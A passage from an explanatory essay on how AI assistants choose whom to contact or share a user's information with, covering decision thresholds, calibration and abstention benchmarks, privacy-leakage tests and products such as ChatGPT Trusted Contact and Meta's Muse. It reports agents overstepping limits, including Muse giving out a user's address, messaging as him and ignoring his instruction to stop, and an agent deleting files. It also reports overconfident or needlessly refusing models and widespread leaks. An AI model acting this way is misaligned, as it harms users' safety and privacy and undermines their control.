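| Dinner invitation | 10 | 2 | 91.7% | 16.7% |
| Location sharing | 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Emergency alert | 1,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 9.1% |

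Hanna has a slightly awkward evening if her assistant invites the wrong friend to dinner, but she may have to move house if it sends her location to the wrong person. While Hanna can answer, the assistant should apply the same threshold to an emergency alert as to location sharing, because asking her a short question is little trouble compared with what is at stake. Once she can't answer, it should still share her location with almost nobody, but it should send the alert even if the choice of contact is quite likely to be wrong.

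In the example with 150 contacts, the top-ranked person was the correct one 84% of the time. That is accurate enough for sending an alert when Hanna can't answer, but not for inviting someone to dinner without asking her.

Alerting all 23 flagged contacts would be a mistake, even though each, at 19%, also clears the 9.1% threshold for an alert. One helper brings most of the benefit, so the 1,000 is gained roughly once, while 19 wrong recipients at 100 each do 1,900 of harm. The threshold assumes that nobody else has been told. If the assistant is alerting someone who is 84% likely to be right, alerting a second person at the same time adds a benefit only in the other 16% of cases, so the second person must be about 38% likely to be right to be worth alerting.

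Before asking a question, an assistant can keep looking for the answer, for example by reading older messages. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice for an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The agent can keep searching or submit a question to a person, after which it must wait for the reply. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. Hanna's assistant might find the neighbour's message about the spare key by searching further.

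The derivation assumes that the user reads the question, but people who face too many prompts may approve them out of habit. If a tired user approves 30% of the assistant's wrong suggestions, asking prevents only 70% of the errors, and the threshold for location sharing falls from 99.90% to 99.86%. That small change hardly justifies sharing a location without asking, though users' inattention is a reason to ask fewer trivial questions.

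### Stated confidence is not the chance of being right

An assistant has only an estimate of p, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any systematic error in that estimate, whether too high or too low, raises the expected loss. Suppose an assistant shares Hanna's location whenever it is 99.9% confident, but is right in only 98% of those cases. Its expected loss each time it shares is 0.02 × 1,010, or about 20 times the loss from asking her.

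Such an error would be hard to discover. Testers would need about 3,000 decisions without a mistake to establish with 95% confidence that an assistant is right at least 99.9% of the time. No user has that many people to share a location with, so the evidence would have to come from other users, whose relationships may be easier or harder to judge.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and made them state their confidence in each answer. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.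 Five models did worse than the honest guesser.

This score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. The most relevant questions for an assistant are those that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models mostly treated their answers to these as guesses, with 25% confidence. It may be just as impossible to tell from Hanna's messages whom she trusts, but having thousands of messages makes a guess about her look better supported than a guess about the kiosk.

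Confidence seems less reliable in tasks with several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' stated chances of success with their results at successive points in a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than a mid-sized open model, but its average calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). Every configuration tested became overconfident towards the end of the task, which is when an assistant would send the message.

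*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate. It suggests this is because agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. The scores were still useful for ranking, so an assistant might use them to choose its top contact. To decide whether that contact meets a threshold, it would first have to recalibrate the scores by replacing each stated confidence with the share of similar cases the agent got right. Because response bias differs so much between models, a designer would have to repeat the recalibration whenever the model changed.

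### Raising the threshold can leave the worst errors

H is the average harm of the wrong choices the assistant actually makes, which are not a random sample of wrong contacts. Suppose 95% of an assistant's wrong choices do 10 units of harm, because a colleague gets a puzzling alert. The other 5% do 10,000 units, because the alert tells an abusive former partner that Hanna is alone and in trouble. The average harm is about 510. If B is 1,000, an alert that Hanna can't confirm is then justified only if p is at least 34%.

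A cautious designer might have the assistant act only on higher scores. This stricter cut-off removes distant acquaintances first but keeps a controlling partner who writes every hour. Mistakes become rarer, but if half of those that remain involve someone dangerous, the average harm is about 5,000 and the required p rises to 83%.

Errors can also be concentrated in certain users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let a future assistant share with various online tools, and trained a model to predict each person's decisions. The model was right 97.6% of the time on average for the fifth of users it predicted best, and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

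The well-predicted users tended to give similar answers in every area. One badly predicted user was happy to share data about travel, health and the home, but mostly refused for finance, shopping and social matters. The model was right about that user 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Sharing personal data selectively is sensible, and many people trust others the same way. Such users could not tell from an overall accuracy figure that the model may predict them poorly.

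### One wrong label, several permissions

If an assistant labels each contact once as trusted or not and uses that label for every decision, one wrong label can make many decisions wrong. Suppose it lets a contact see Hanna's location, use her door code and receive her alerts, and believes the contact's requests for money. Each of these four judgments has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they were independent, all four would be wrong about six times in a million. If they all depend on the same label, all four are wrong 5% of the time, which is 8,000 times as often.

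The expected number of wrong permissions is 0.2 whether the errors are independent or come from a shared label, so counting errors would show no difference. The expected harm differs because permissions can be more dangerous in combination. Someone who has the door code and can also see when Hanna is at home is more dangerous than two strangers with one permission each. Suppose either permission alone would cause 1,000 units of harm in the wrong hands, and the two together would cause 10,000. The expected harm is then 120 units with independent errors and 500 with a shared label.

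Separate judgments for each permission would help only if they relied on different evidence. Four prompts run on the same message history will probably produce the same mistake. Even different kinds of evidence may not be enough. Girard and colleagues found a handful of pairs whom human raters misjudged more often than expected by chance, whether the raters read the conversation, heard it or watched it.

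Earlier conclusions can also influence later ones. In the permission study, the model received recommendations based on what similar users had decided, and Wu and colleagues found that it tended to follow them even when they were wrong. Similarly, an assistant might see that a contact already has Hanna's location and infer that she trusts them with her door code, even though the assistant itself decided to share the location.

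*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this kind of propagation into a formula. Write s for the share of actions that nobody reviews, c for the cost of reviewing one action, h for the harm expected from one unreviewed action, and β for how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is

c × (1 − s) + h × s × (1 + β × s)

If errors don't spread, β is 0, and the best policy is to review everything when h is larger than c and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, each additional unreviewed action does more harm than the last, because it builds on others that nobody checked. Reviewing some actions can then be worthwhile even when the harm from a single unreviewed action is smaller than the burden of checking it. When h exceeds c, the formula gives zero unreviewed actions.

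### Letting the model abstain

Selective prediction lets a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, so it doesn't have to guess about every contact. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains the two numbers that describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

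Wu and colleagues tested this on their permission data, which contained 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the user's past decisions | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Statistical model of similar users' decisions | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

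Abstaining improved accuracy considerably, but users would have had to decide roughly three quarters of the requests themselves. The language model was slightly better than the statistical model when both had to answer every request, but it was worse at selecting which answers to keep. When both could abstain, it answered fewer requests, and its error rate on those was more than twice as high.

Even 95.8% is far below the 99.9% needed to share a location unasked in the earlier example. The data were also easier than real life, because Wu and colleagues kept only answers of "always share" or "never share". When the combined model answered every request, it granted 15.2% of those that users would have refused. Its precision was still 92.8%, but only because users allowed 69% of requests. If users had allowed 10%, which may be closer to how people treat their home address, precision would have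 been 38%.

### Whether language models know when to defer

Language models often answer when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and tests that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. Larger models did little better, and additional reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average.

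More recent models know more, but they don't necessarily abstain when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures both knowledge and abstention on factual questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, and otherwise abstained or answered in part. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often than its predecessor when uncertain, and that its rate of wrong answers on the same measure rose by 14 points to 50%.

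An assistant should also be more cautious when mistakes have worse consequences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and raised the penalty step by step. The models kept answering almost everything, even when abstaining on most questions would have scored higher. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found models insensitive to the penalty, but they learned to abstain when it was part of their training.

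DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success with prompts. They gave eight models real decisions that people had made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. The model could act on its own prediction or escalate to a human. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Two models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. Replacing one of these models with another could therefore unintentionally change how often an assistant interrupts its user.

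When told that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, the models should have acted only if accuracy was above 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating in 64.7% of cases by default, and in 87.1% when it was told how bad a wrong decision was relative to escalating and had more time to reason. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation made almost no mistakes, but its score fell to about 84% without the accuracy figure because it made one up.

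The arithmetic is therefore the easy part, and a designer could leave it to ordinary software, which would compare a probability with a fixed threshold and always account for the penalty. But the software would still need a trustworthy probability that Hanna trusts her cousin with her address, and nobody can supply an accuracy figure for that judgment like the one these models received.

Agents can also fail to notice that they lack information. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested them on data-analysis tasks with a missing detail. Told to ask only when necessary, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the ambiguous tasks in one set and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. In the other set, where the tasks didn't say how success would be measured, GPT-5.4 never asked and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked 5% of the time. Answers helped the agents that got them, so the weakness was in recognising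 that a detail was missing.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, found similar failures in programming and database tasks. Some agents were confident in wrong beliefs, and others noticed their uncertainty but went ahead anyway. Training made a mid-sized model better at asking for help, and the gain carried over from one kind of task to the other. That is encouraging, but a missing detail in a programming task eventually causes something to fail, whereas an assistant that wrongly treats a manager as a close friend may never run into anything that contradicts it.

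### When doing nothing does more harm

A critic can fairly object that this caution also harms people, since an assistant that stays silent while its user lies injured on the kitchen floor has decided not to call for help.

Some caution is wasteful. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compared models that choose which legal ruling supports an argument, or say that none of the options does. The model that made the fewest wrong choices also abstained on about one in four questions that had a correct answer. A lawyer may accept this, since a false citation can lead to sanctions, but an assistant that abstained this often on dinner invitations would be pointless. At 95% certainty, inviting someone without asking first has an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 1 for asking. *Commit or Abstain?* argues that the tool's user, not its vendor, should decide how much risk is acceptable. By the same reasoning,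 Hanna should set the values of B and H.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, where the user must confirm however accurate the system seems to be. The arithmetic supports this for location sharing. The objection to requiring confirmation is strongest when the user can't answer. An emergency alert, for example, would have to wait for confirmation from someone who may be unconscious.

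Hanna has been silent for a day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she needs help, worth 1,000 if the right person hears of it, and a 90% chance of a false alarm that costs 5 in embarrassment. The top-ranked contact is right with a probability of 84%, and a wrong one does 100 of harm. The expected value of sending the alert is

0.84 × (0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 5) − 0.16 × 100 = 64

So the assistant should alert somebody, even though Hanna is probably fine and it isn't sure whom to choose. The expected value of an alert turns negative once the average harm of a wrong choice passes about 500. It is about −720 if that harm is 5,000, as in the earlier example where half the wrong choices were dangerous people, so in that case it is better to alert nobody.

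H also depends on what the message contains. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing, and Horvitz generally recommends "doing less" in this way under uncertainty. Hanna's assistant could ask a contact to call her, without mentioning where she is or that she has been silent for a day. A colleague might be puzzled but would learn almost nothing. A former partner would learn less than from a full alert, though perhaps still enough to turn up at her door.

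## How assistants choose people now, and which safeguards fit

An assistant can contact someone the user has named, suggest someone and wait for confirmation, or infer whom to contact and act without asking. Companies mostly ask users to name the contact when a mistake could be serious, as with suicide alerts and locked accounts. The personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026 mix the other two designs, asking before some actions and taking others on their own.

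### Naming one person in advance

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact leaves the choice entirely to the user. An adult enters one other adult's email address in the settings, and preferably a phone number too. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* recommends choosing someone the user can usually reach and who could check in on them. This advice is about trust for a particular purpose, so it would rule out a close friend whom the user can rarely reach.

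The other person then receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. The feature stays inactive until they do. Acceptance is evidence from the other person, which no model of Hanna's messages can provide. This matters because friendships are often one-sided, as the student survey by Almaatouq and colleagues showed. Someone who accepts has agreed to the role and shown that the address works, though they may still miss an alert that arrives while they are asleep.

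The alert process starts when automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates serious danger. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), no alert goes out without this review.

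The contact receives a short alert that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to get in touch with the user and a link to advice on how to talk about it. The alert doesn't include the conversation. A wrong recipient would still learn something very private, but much less than if the assistant had forwarded what the user wrote.

Either person can end the arrangement. The user can change or remove the contact in the settings at any time. The contact has to write to OpenAI's support team to be removed. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that this can take up to a week, so someone who has asked to leave the role might still get an alert. If a person actively declines an invitation, the same user can't invite them again. This protects people from repeated pressure, but it makes a hasty refusal final.

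These steps guard well against false alarms and unwilling helpers, but less well against a dangerous contact. The reviewers judge whether the user is at risk, and OpenAI describes no step for judging whether the contact is part of the problem. A controlling partner could enter his own address while holding his girlfriend's phone, or she might have named him when the relationship was better. He would readily accept the invitation. The warning before the review gives her a chance to remove him, but only if she thinks of it during a crisis.

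The feature would not help Hanna either, because it responds to what a user writes in ChatGPT, and a person lying injured on the kitchen floor would not be writing. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

### Recovery contacts and emergency contacts

Apple, Google and Facebook have also asked users to name people, but each scheme gives the named person a different power.

| Scheme | What the named person receives or can do |
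|---|---|
| Apple and Google recovery contacts | help the owner of a locked account prove who they are |
| Facebook trusted contacts (discontinued) | supply one of several codes that together unlocked an account |
| iPhone emergency contacts | receive the phone's location after an emergency call |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | receive a short alert about suicide risk |

An Apple recovery contact can generate a code for a friend who is locked out, but can't open the friend's account. Google's version works similarly. A hostile contact would need other information to use the code. An iPhone emergency contact receives information that a hostile person could use to do harm without anything else, but only after the phone's owner or a crash or fall detector has started a call to the emergency services.

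Facebook introduced its trusted contacts in 2013. Users chose three to five friends, and someone who was locked out had to collect codes from three of them. Requiring several people to agree can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose a user chose five friends, each with a 5% chance of being dishonest and an 80% chance of being reachable. With a single contact, 5% of users would have chosen a dishonest person and 20% would get no answer. With three out of five, the chance that enough dishonest friends could combine is about 0.1%, and the chance that too few are reachable is about 6%. (Both figures assume that the friends are independent, which five members of one family or one office are not.)

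An assistant could use the same rule for access, for example by opening Hanna's door only if two of the people she has named agree that someone should check on her. The rule doesn't protect secrets, because each person the assistant asks about Hanna's health learns something about it, whether or not the others agree.

### What personal agents may do with messages

Meta's agent, Muse, runs on its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps a user connects. Users decide whether it can only read their email or also send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Users can look through a record of what Muse has done and plans to do, disconnect an app, or tell Muse to forget something.

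OpenAI's agents, called dots, can each connect to more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses tools that can read but not change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and they must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions a separate check before dots act.

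The permissions that Meta and OpenAI describe mostly concern apps and types of action, such as reading, sending or buying, but Hanna's trust varies by person and subject. If she lets an assistant send email, it can write to her sister, her manager and her former partner alike, unless she thinks to make a rule about one of them beforehand.

Asking before each action would solve this if people read what they approve. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, suggests two meals with prices and waits for approval before ordering. The user can check that suggestion at a glance, but a choice of people needs more explanation. If the prompt is "Alert your sister, who calls every Sunday, or your neighbour, who has your spare key?", Hanna can correct a reason that is out of date, for instance if the neighbour has moved. She can't do that with "Notify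 emergency contact?", which gives no name or reason. If a prompt leaves out the recipient or the text of the message, she may approve the mistake it was meant to prevent.

A list of suggestions also influences whom people think of. If the model ranks Hanna's contacts by how often she is in touch with them and shows the top three, she may choose her sister from the list and never consider the neighbour. Asking her to confirm prevents the assistant from relying on someone she doesn't trust, but the assistant still misses the neighbour, whom she does trust. A designer could reduce this problem by having the assistant ask her to name someone before showing suggestions.

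### Documented mistakes

In September 2026, the Toronto technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle the buyers for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal and gave a buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb didn't know about the visit until afterwards (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

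*Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, reports that Robb had given Muse the address as the place for collection. A buyer who collects an item needs an address, so the recipient was arguably the right one. The mistake was that Muse sent it without checking with Robb that it was time. Meta lists emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions, but a Marketplace reply can do as much harm. If Meta's description of the Sentinel is accurate, that program must have let the message through.

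Chatbots Behaving Badly adds that Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested the instruction with friends, Muse shared it again. A chat instruction is evidently a weak safeguard. Ordinary software could have withheld the address from Muse until Robb released it to a particular buyer, whatever Muse had concluded about that buyer.

Agents can also have the wrong contact details for the right person. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the two assistants gave out a Spanish engineer's private number as that of pharmacies and shops, and he received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months as a result. If an assistant looked up a missing number for Hanna's sister in the same way, it could choose the right person and still tell a stranger that Hanna was in trouble.

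Assistants can also act on the wrong person when two people have similar records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test in a simulated shop where a lookup matched two customers. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Showing every match reduced both errors, but even a partly hidden list revealed the other customer's street name. A better method was to have the user supply their street and the server check it, so the agent never saw the other customer's record. If the user was truthful, neither error could then occur.

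The method gives less protection against someone who lies, because the server answers anyone who knows the street. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* therefore also recommends proper authentication. The weakness is serious in social delegation, since a former partner knows Hanna's street, her birthday and probably her first pet.

Agents may learn risky shortcuts from their own mistakes. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent failed to send an email because it had entered two people's names instead of their addresses. It then wrote itself a guideline that when several contacts match a name, it should choose by exact name, same city or most recent contact, and ask the user if the choice is still ambiguous. Asking is sensible, but choosing the most recent contact reintroduces the frequency problem. If Hanna has two contacts called Anna, a colleague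 who wrote this morning and a cousin, the agent might send the colleague the biopsy news meant for the cousin.

### Tests of who gets what

When a task says who should receive a message, agents usually write to that person. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that share a computer system, reports nine checks of whether 14 models messaged the named recipient. Between 10 and 14 models did so in each check, for a total of 108 out of 126 (86%). The benchmark's scores don't measure this, because they depend on the wording of the message. In one scenario, 13 models got credit although only 11 had written to the right person.

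An assistant must choose suitable content as well as the right recipient. Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Capable but Careless*. They use the concept of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, Hanna's diagnosis can properly go from her doctor to her sister but not to her manager, a distinction that a general label such as "secret" or "public" doesn't capture.

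Each of their 117 scenarios gives an agent a simulated set of apps, an everyday request and a recipient. Some items in the apps must appear in the message and others must not. An agent completes the task if it includes everything required, and it leaks if it includes anything prohibited. It can do both at once. Goel and Gurevych also calculate how often agents leak when they don't refuse:

leakage when acting = overall leakage / (1 − share of tasks refused)

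GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios where it acted. The table shows overall results for five of the 15 agents, with a separate column for the 24 scenarios in which the same content would suit one recipient but not another.

| Agent | Completed the task | Leaked | Refused | Leaked, recipient scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
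| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Leakage averaged 67.9% across all 15 agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed tasks best but was also the worst at withholding information, so a designer who chose an agent by its success rate could easily choose the one that withholds the least.

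Goel and Gurevych describe the last column as leakage when acting, but each model's figures for the three types of scenario add up to its overall leakage, which counts refusals as clean. GPT-5.4's 12.5% may therefore be lower partly because it often refuses. That figure also represents only three leaks in 24 scenarios.

The researchers generated the scenarios by searching for requests that led other models to complete the task and disclose too much, so these rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. But the leaks also occurred when agents operated the apps themselves. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all twelve items, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner.

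When agents had to write down who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for that person before composing the message, average leakage when acting fell from 51.7% to 16.2% in the three models tested, and the share of completed tasks rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Having a separate model remove sensitive content afterwards reduced overall leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but completed tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the second model had no information about the message's purpose. Considering the recipient before writing evidently works better, though about one in six messages would still leak.

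Newer models still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications. Leakage ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google's agent software. Here, too, the researchers worded the requests to make leaks more likely, without asking for private information. A typical request was for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents.

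Agents protected information that looks sensitive much better than information whose sensitivity depends on the reader. Average leakage was 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Calendars leaked the most, and WhatsApp received the most leaks. Both findings are relevant to Hanna, whose hospital appointment is in her calendar and whose family chats on WhatsApp.

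Guo and colleagues also ran each task five times and counted it as a leak if any of the runs leaked, which raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. That is a surprisingly small increase. If Claude Opus 5 leaked at random in 32.5% of runs, the chance of at least one leak in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.325)⁵ = 86%

An increase of 19 points would bring it only to about 52%. The leaks therefore mostly recur on the same tasks, so running an agent several times and comparing the results would miss many of them.

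Neither privacy benchmark tests whether agents follow a particular user's wishes. Guo and colleagues decided what to protect by asking a language model to judge each disclosure from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and they kept only the items that all three judged inappropriate. This is a reasonable way to find widely shared norms, but Hanna's decision to tell her running partner about the biopsy and not her sister goes against the usual norm of putting family first. The task also specifies the recipient in both benchmarks and in the *CLASHarness* checks, so none of them tests whether an agent would choose the right person for an emergency alert.

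### People who never name anyone

Asking people to name a trusted contact helps only those who do it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many ChatGPT users have a Trusted Contact, and comparable figures for Apple and Google are hard to find. As a rough indication, only about half of the participants in the phone survey by Trapp and colleagues had marked any favourites in their address book. Marking favourites is much easier than naming someone for a suicide alert, which involves thinking about an unpleasant possibility and having an awkward conversation.

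Suppose 1,000 people who live alone need help, and 200 of them have named someone. Suppose also that a named person is suitable 95% of the time, and that an inferred one is suitable 84% of the time, as in the earlier example with 150 contacts. Now suppose the assistant had suggested names to the other 800 during setup, and half had confirmed someone.

| Design | Suitable person alerted | Unsuitable person alerted | Nobody alerted |
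|---|---|---|---|
| Naming only | 190 | 10 | 800 |
| Naming, then inference for the rest | 862 | 138 | 0 |
| Naming and suggestions | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| Naming and suggestions, then inference for the rest | 906 | 94 | 0 |

An assistant that refused to infer anything would leave 800 people without help to avoid 128 wrong alerts. Someone with a broken hip is much better off if the assistant alerts a puzzled colleague than if it alerts nobody. This is a strong argument for inference in emergencies. The benefit of suggestions also indicates that an assistant should infer early, while the user can still correct it.

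However, 84% is probably too high for the people who remain. It assumes that five of a user's contacts would be suitable, and people may put off naming anyone because nobody comes to mind. With one suitable contact, the same model would find that person 36% of the time, and with none it would always be wrong. At 36%, inference in the last row of the table would alert 144 suitable people and 256 unsuitable ones.

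Inference may still find people whom users overlook. Hanna might not think of her neighbour as someone she trusts, and she is unlikely to name him for a feature that deals with suicide. But an assistant that found his message about the spare key could suggest him as the person to knock on her door. It would be inferring only that he can do this job, which the messages show, and not how close he is to Hanna.

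### Matching safeguards to errors

No single safeguard covers all the errors described so far, and some safeguards make other errors worse.

| Error | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label opens everything | separate permissions for each task | users get more questions |
| The model misjudges a relationship | suggestion and confirmation | the user approves without reading |
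| A dangerous person controls the user's phone | confirmation through another channel | the person controls that channel too |
| A relationship ends | expiry and regular review | the permission lapses just before an emergency |
| The assistant acts too soon | small steps that it can reverse | help arrives later |
| Nobody suitable exists | a professional service | false alarms |

**Separate permissions** already exist in schemes where users name their contacts. An Apple recovery contact gets no suicide alerts and a ChatGPT Trusted Contact can't unlock an account, so a user can give the roles to different people. General agents can't separate permissions this way if they rely on a single label such as "close friend". They could instead store narrow facts with their sources, such as "may know about the biopsy, because Hanna told her in March".

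An assistant could limit the number of questions by asking about a permission when it first needs it. This works for dinner invitations and door codes but not for emergencies, so the assistant has to ask about those in advance.

**Confirmation in another channel** is the hardest safeguard to provide. A partner who reads Hanna's phone will see a question such as "Should we stop sharing your location with him?", and that alone could put her in danger. Muse keeps a record of past and planned actions, which is useful to an honest user, but anyone else who holds the phone may be able to read it. An assistant could instead ask on a work computer, or wait until the user opens a privacy page that covers many settings, so visiting it reveals nothing. It could also let her remove a contact without notifying that person.

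All of these measures assume that the user has a private device. Mehrotra (2026) writes in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that spyware, tracking and shared accounts need human help. An assistant on a monitored phone cannot reliably tell from that phone who else is reading the conversation. When there are signs that someone is controlling the user, the assistant should not promise confidentiality, and it may help more by suggesting an advice service that the user can contact from somewhere else.

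An **expiry date** limits how long an outdated choice stays in effect. If 5% of named contacts become unsuitable each year, about 23% will be unsuitable after five years. A yearly review that caught every change would keep the share at 5% or less. OpenAI doesn't mention an expiry date for Trusted Contact, so a nomination apparently lasts until one of the two people ends it.

If a user doesn't respond when asked to review a permission, what should happen next depends on the permission. Location sharing should stop, because the user can easily restart it. An emergency contact should remain until the user names another, because someone too ill or depressed to answer a reminder is more likely than most people to need that contact. If the user's messages mention a breakup or a change of address, the assistant could ask for a review earlier, which would be a modest and fairly safe use of inference.

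**Reversible steps** give the user time to notice an error. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recalls that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then described how it deleted files from her Mac. Deleted files can be restored from a backup, but an address can't be taken back once a former partner has seen it. Few actions in social delegation are reversible, so designers have to create ones that are. For example, an assistant can write a draft, hold a message for ten minutes, share a location for an hour or issue a door code that works once.

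In an emergency, the assistant should first try to contact the user. Hanna's assistant could ring her phone, then speak through a loudspeaker at home, and only then ask somebody to call her. Each step takes a few minutes and rules out some false alarms. If her phone battery was flat and she answers at home, the assistant doesn't have to tell anyone else.

**A professional service** doesn't depend on whom Hanna trusts. A monitoring centre can ring her and send someone to the door, and its staff have no history with her. This makes it a good fallback for people who have no suitable contact or whose closest contact may be the danger. Given what happened to the Spanish engineer, the assistant should take the service's number from a fixed list that people maintain.

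If a million users each went silent for a day once a year, and 10% of them needed help, calling the emergency services each time would produce 900,000 false alarms a year. A neighbour who knocks on the door can filter out most of these with little effort. Some people also have good reasons to fear a visit from the police. Users could choose the fallback in advance, as they choose a contact, and those with no one to name might find the fallback easier to choose.

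### Contacts who never agreed

The three designs treat the other person very differently. A Trusted Contact receives an invitation, learns what the role involves and can refuse. OpenAI says its legal basis for handling the contact's details is a legitimate interest in protecting people's safety, and the contact can object by declining or leaving. OpenAI uses the details only to run and secure the feature.

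To find out which of Hanna's 150 contacts she trusts, an assistant has to assess all of them, including at least 145 who will get no invitation. They wrote to Hanna, not to a company that ranks her friends. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* discusses an earlier OpenAI agent that could read a user's calendar and email, and asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* classes data from connected services as "User Content". If that includes email, a message in which Hanna's sister confides in her about a divorce counts as Hanna's content, even though the private information is her sister's.

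An assistant's score of someone differs from a private opinion because it can persist, move between apps and influence decisions that its subject never hears about. Hanna needs nobody's consent to decide that her cousin is unreliable, and a secretary might have drawn the same conclusion from her letters, but an opinion like that stays with one person and fades. If one company supplied assistants to everyone in Hanna's building, it could also combine twenty households' opinions of the same neighbour, which none of the households could do alone.

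Deleting such information later is difficult. Sataua reports that users can stop dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that this doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, says there is "no taking back" data that an agent has seen. Unlike the user, her contacts didn't choose to connect the account.

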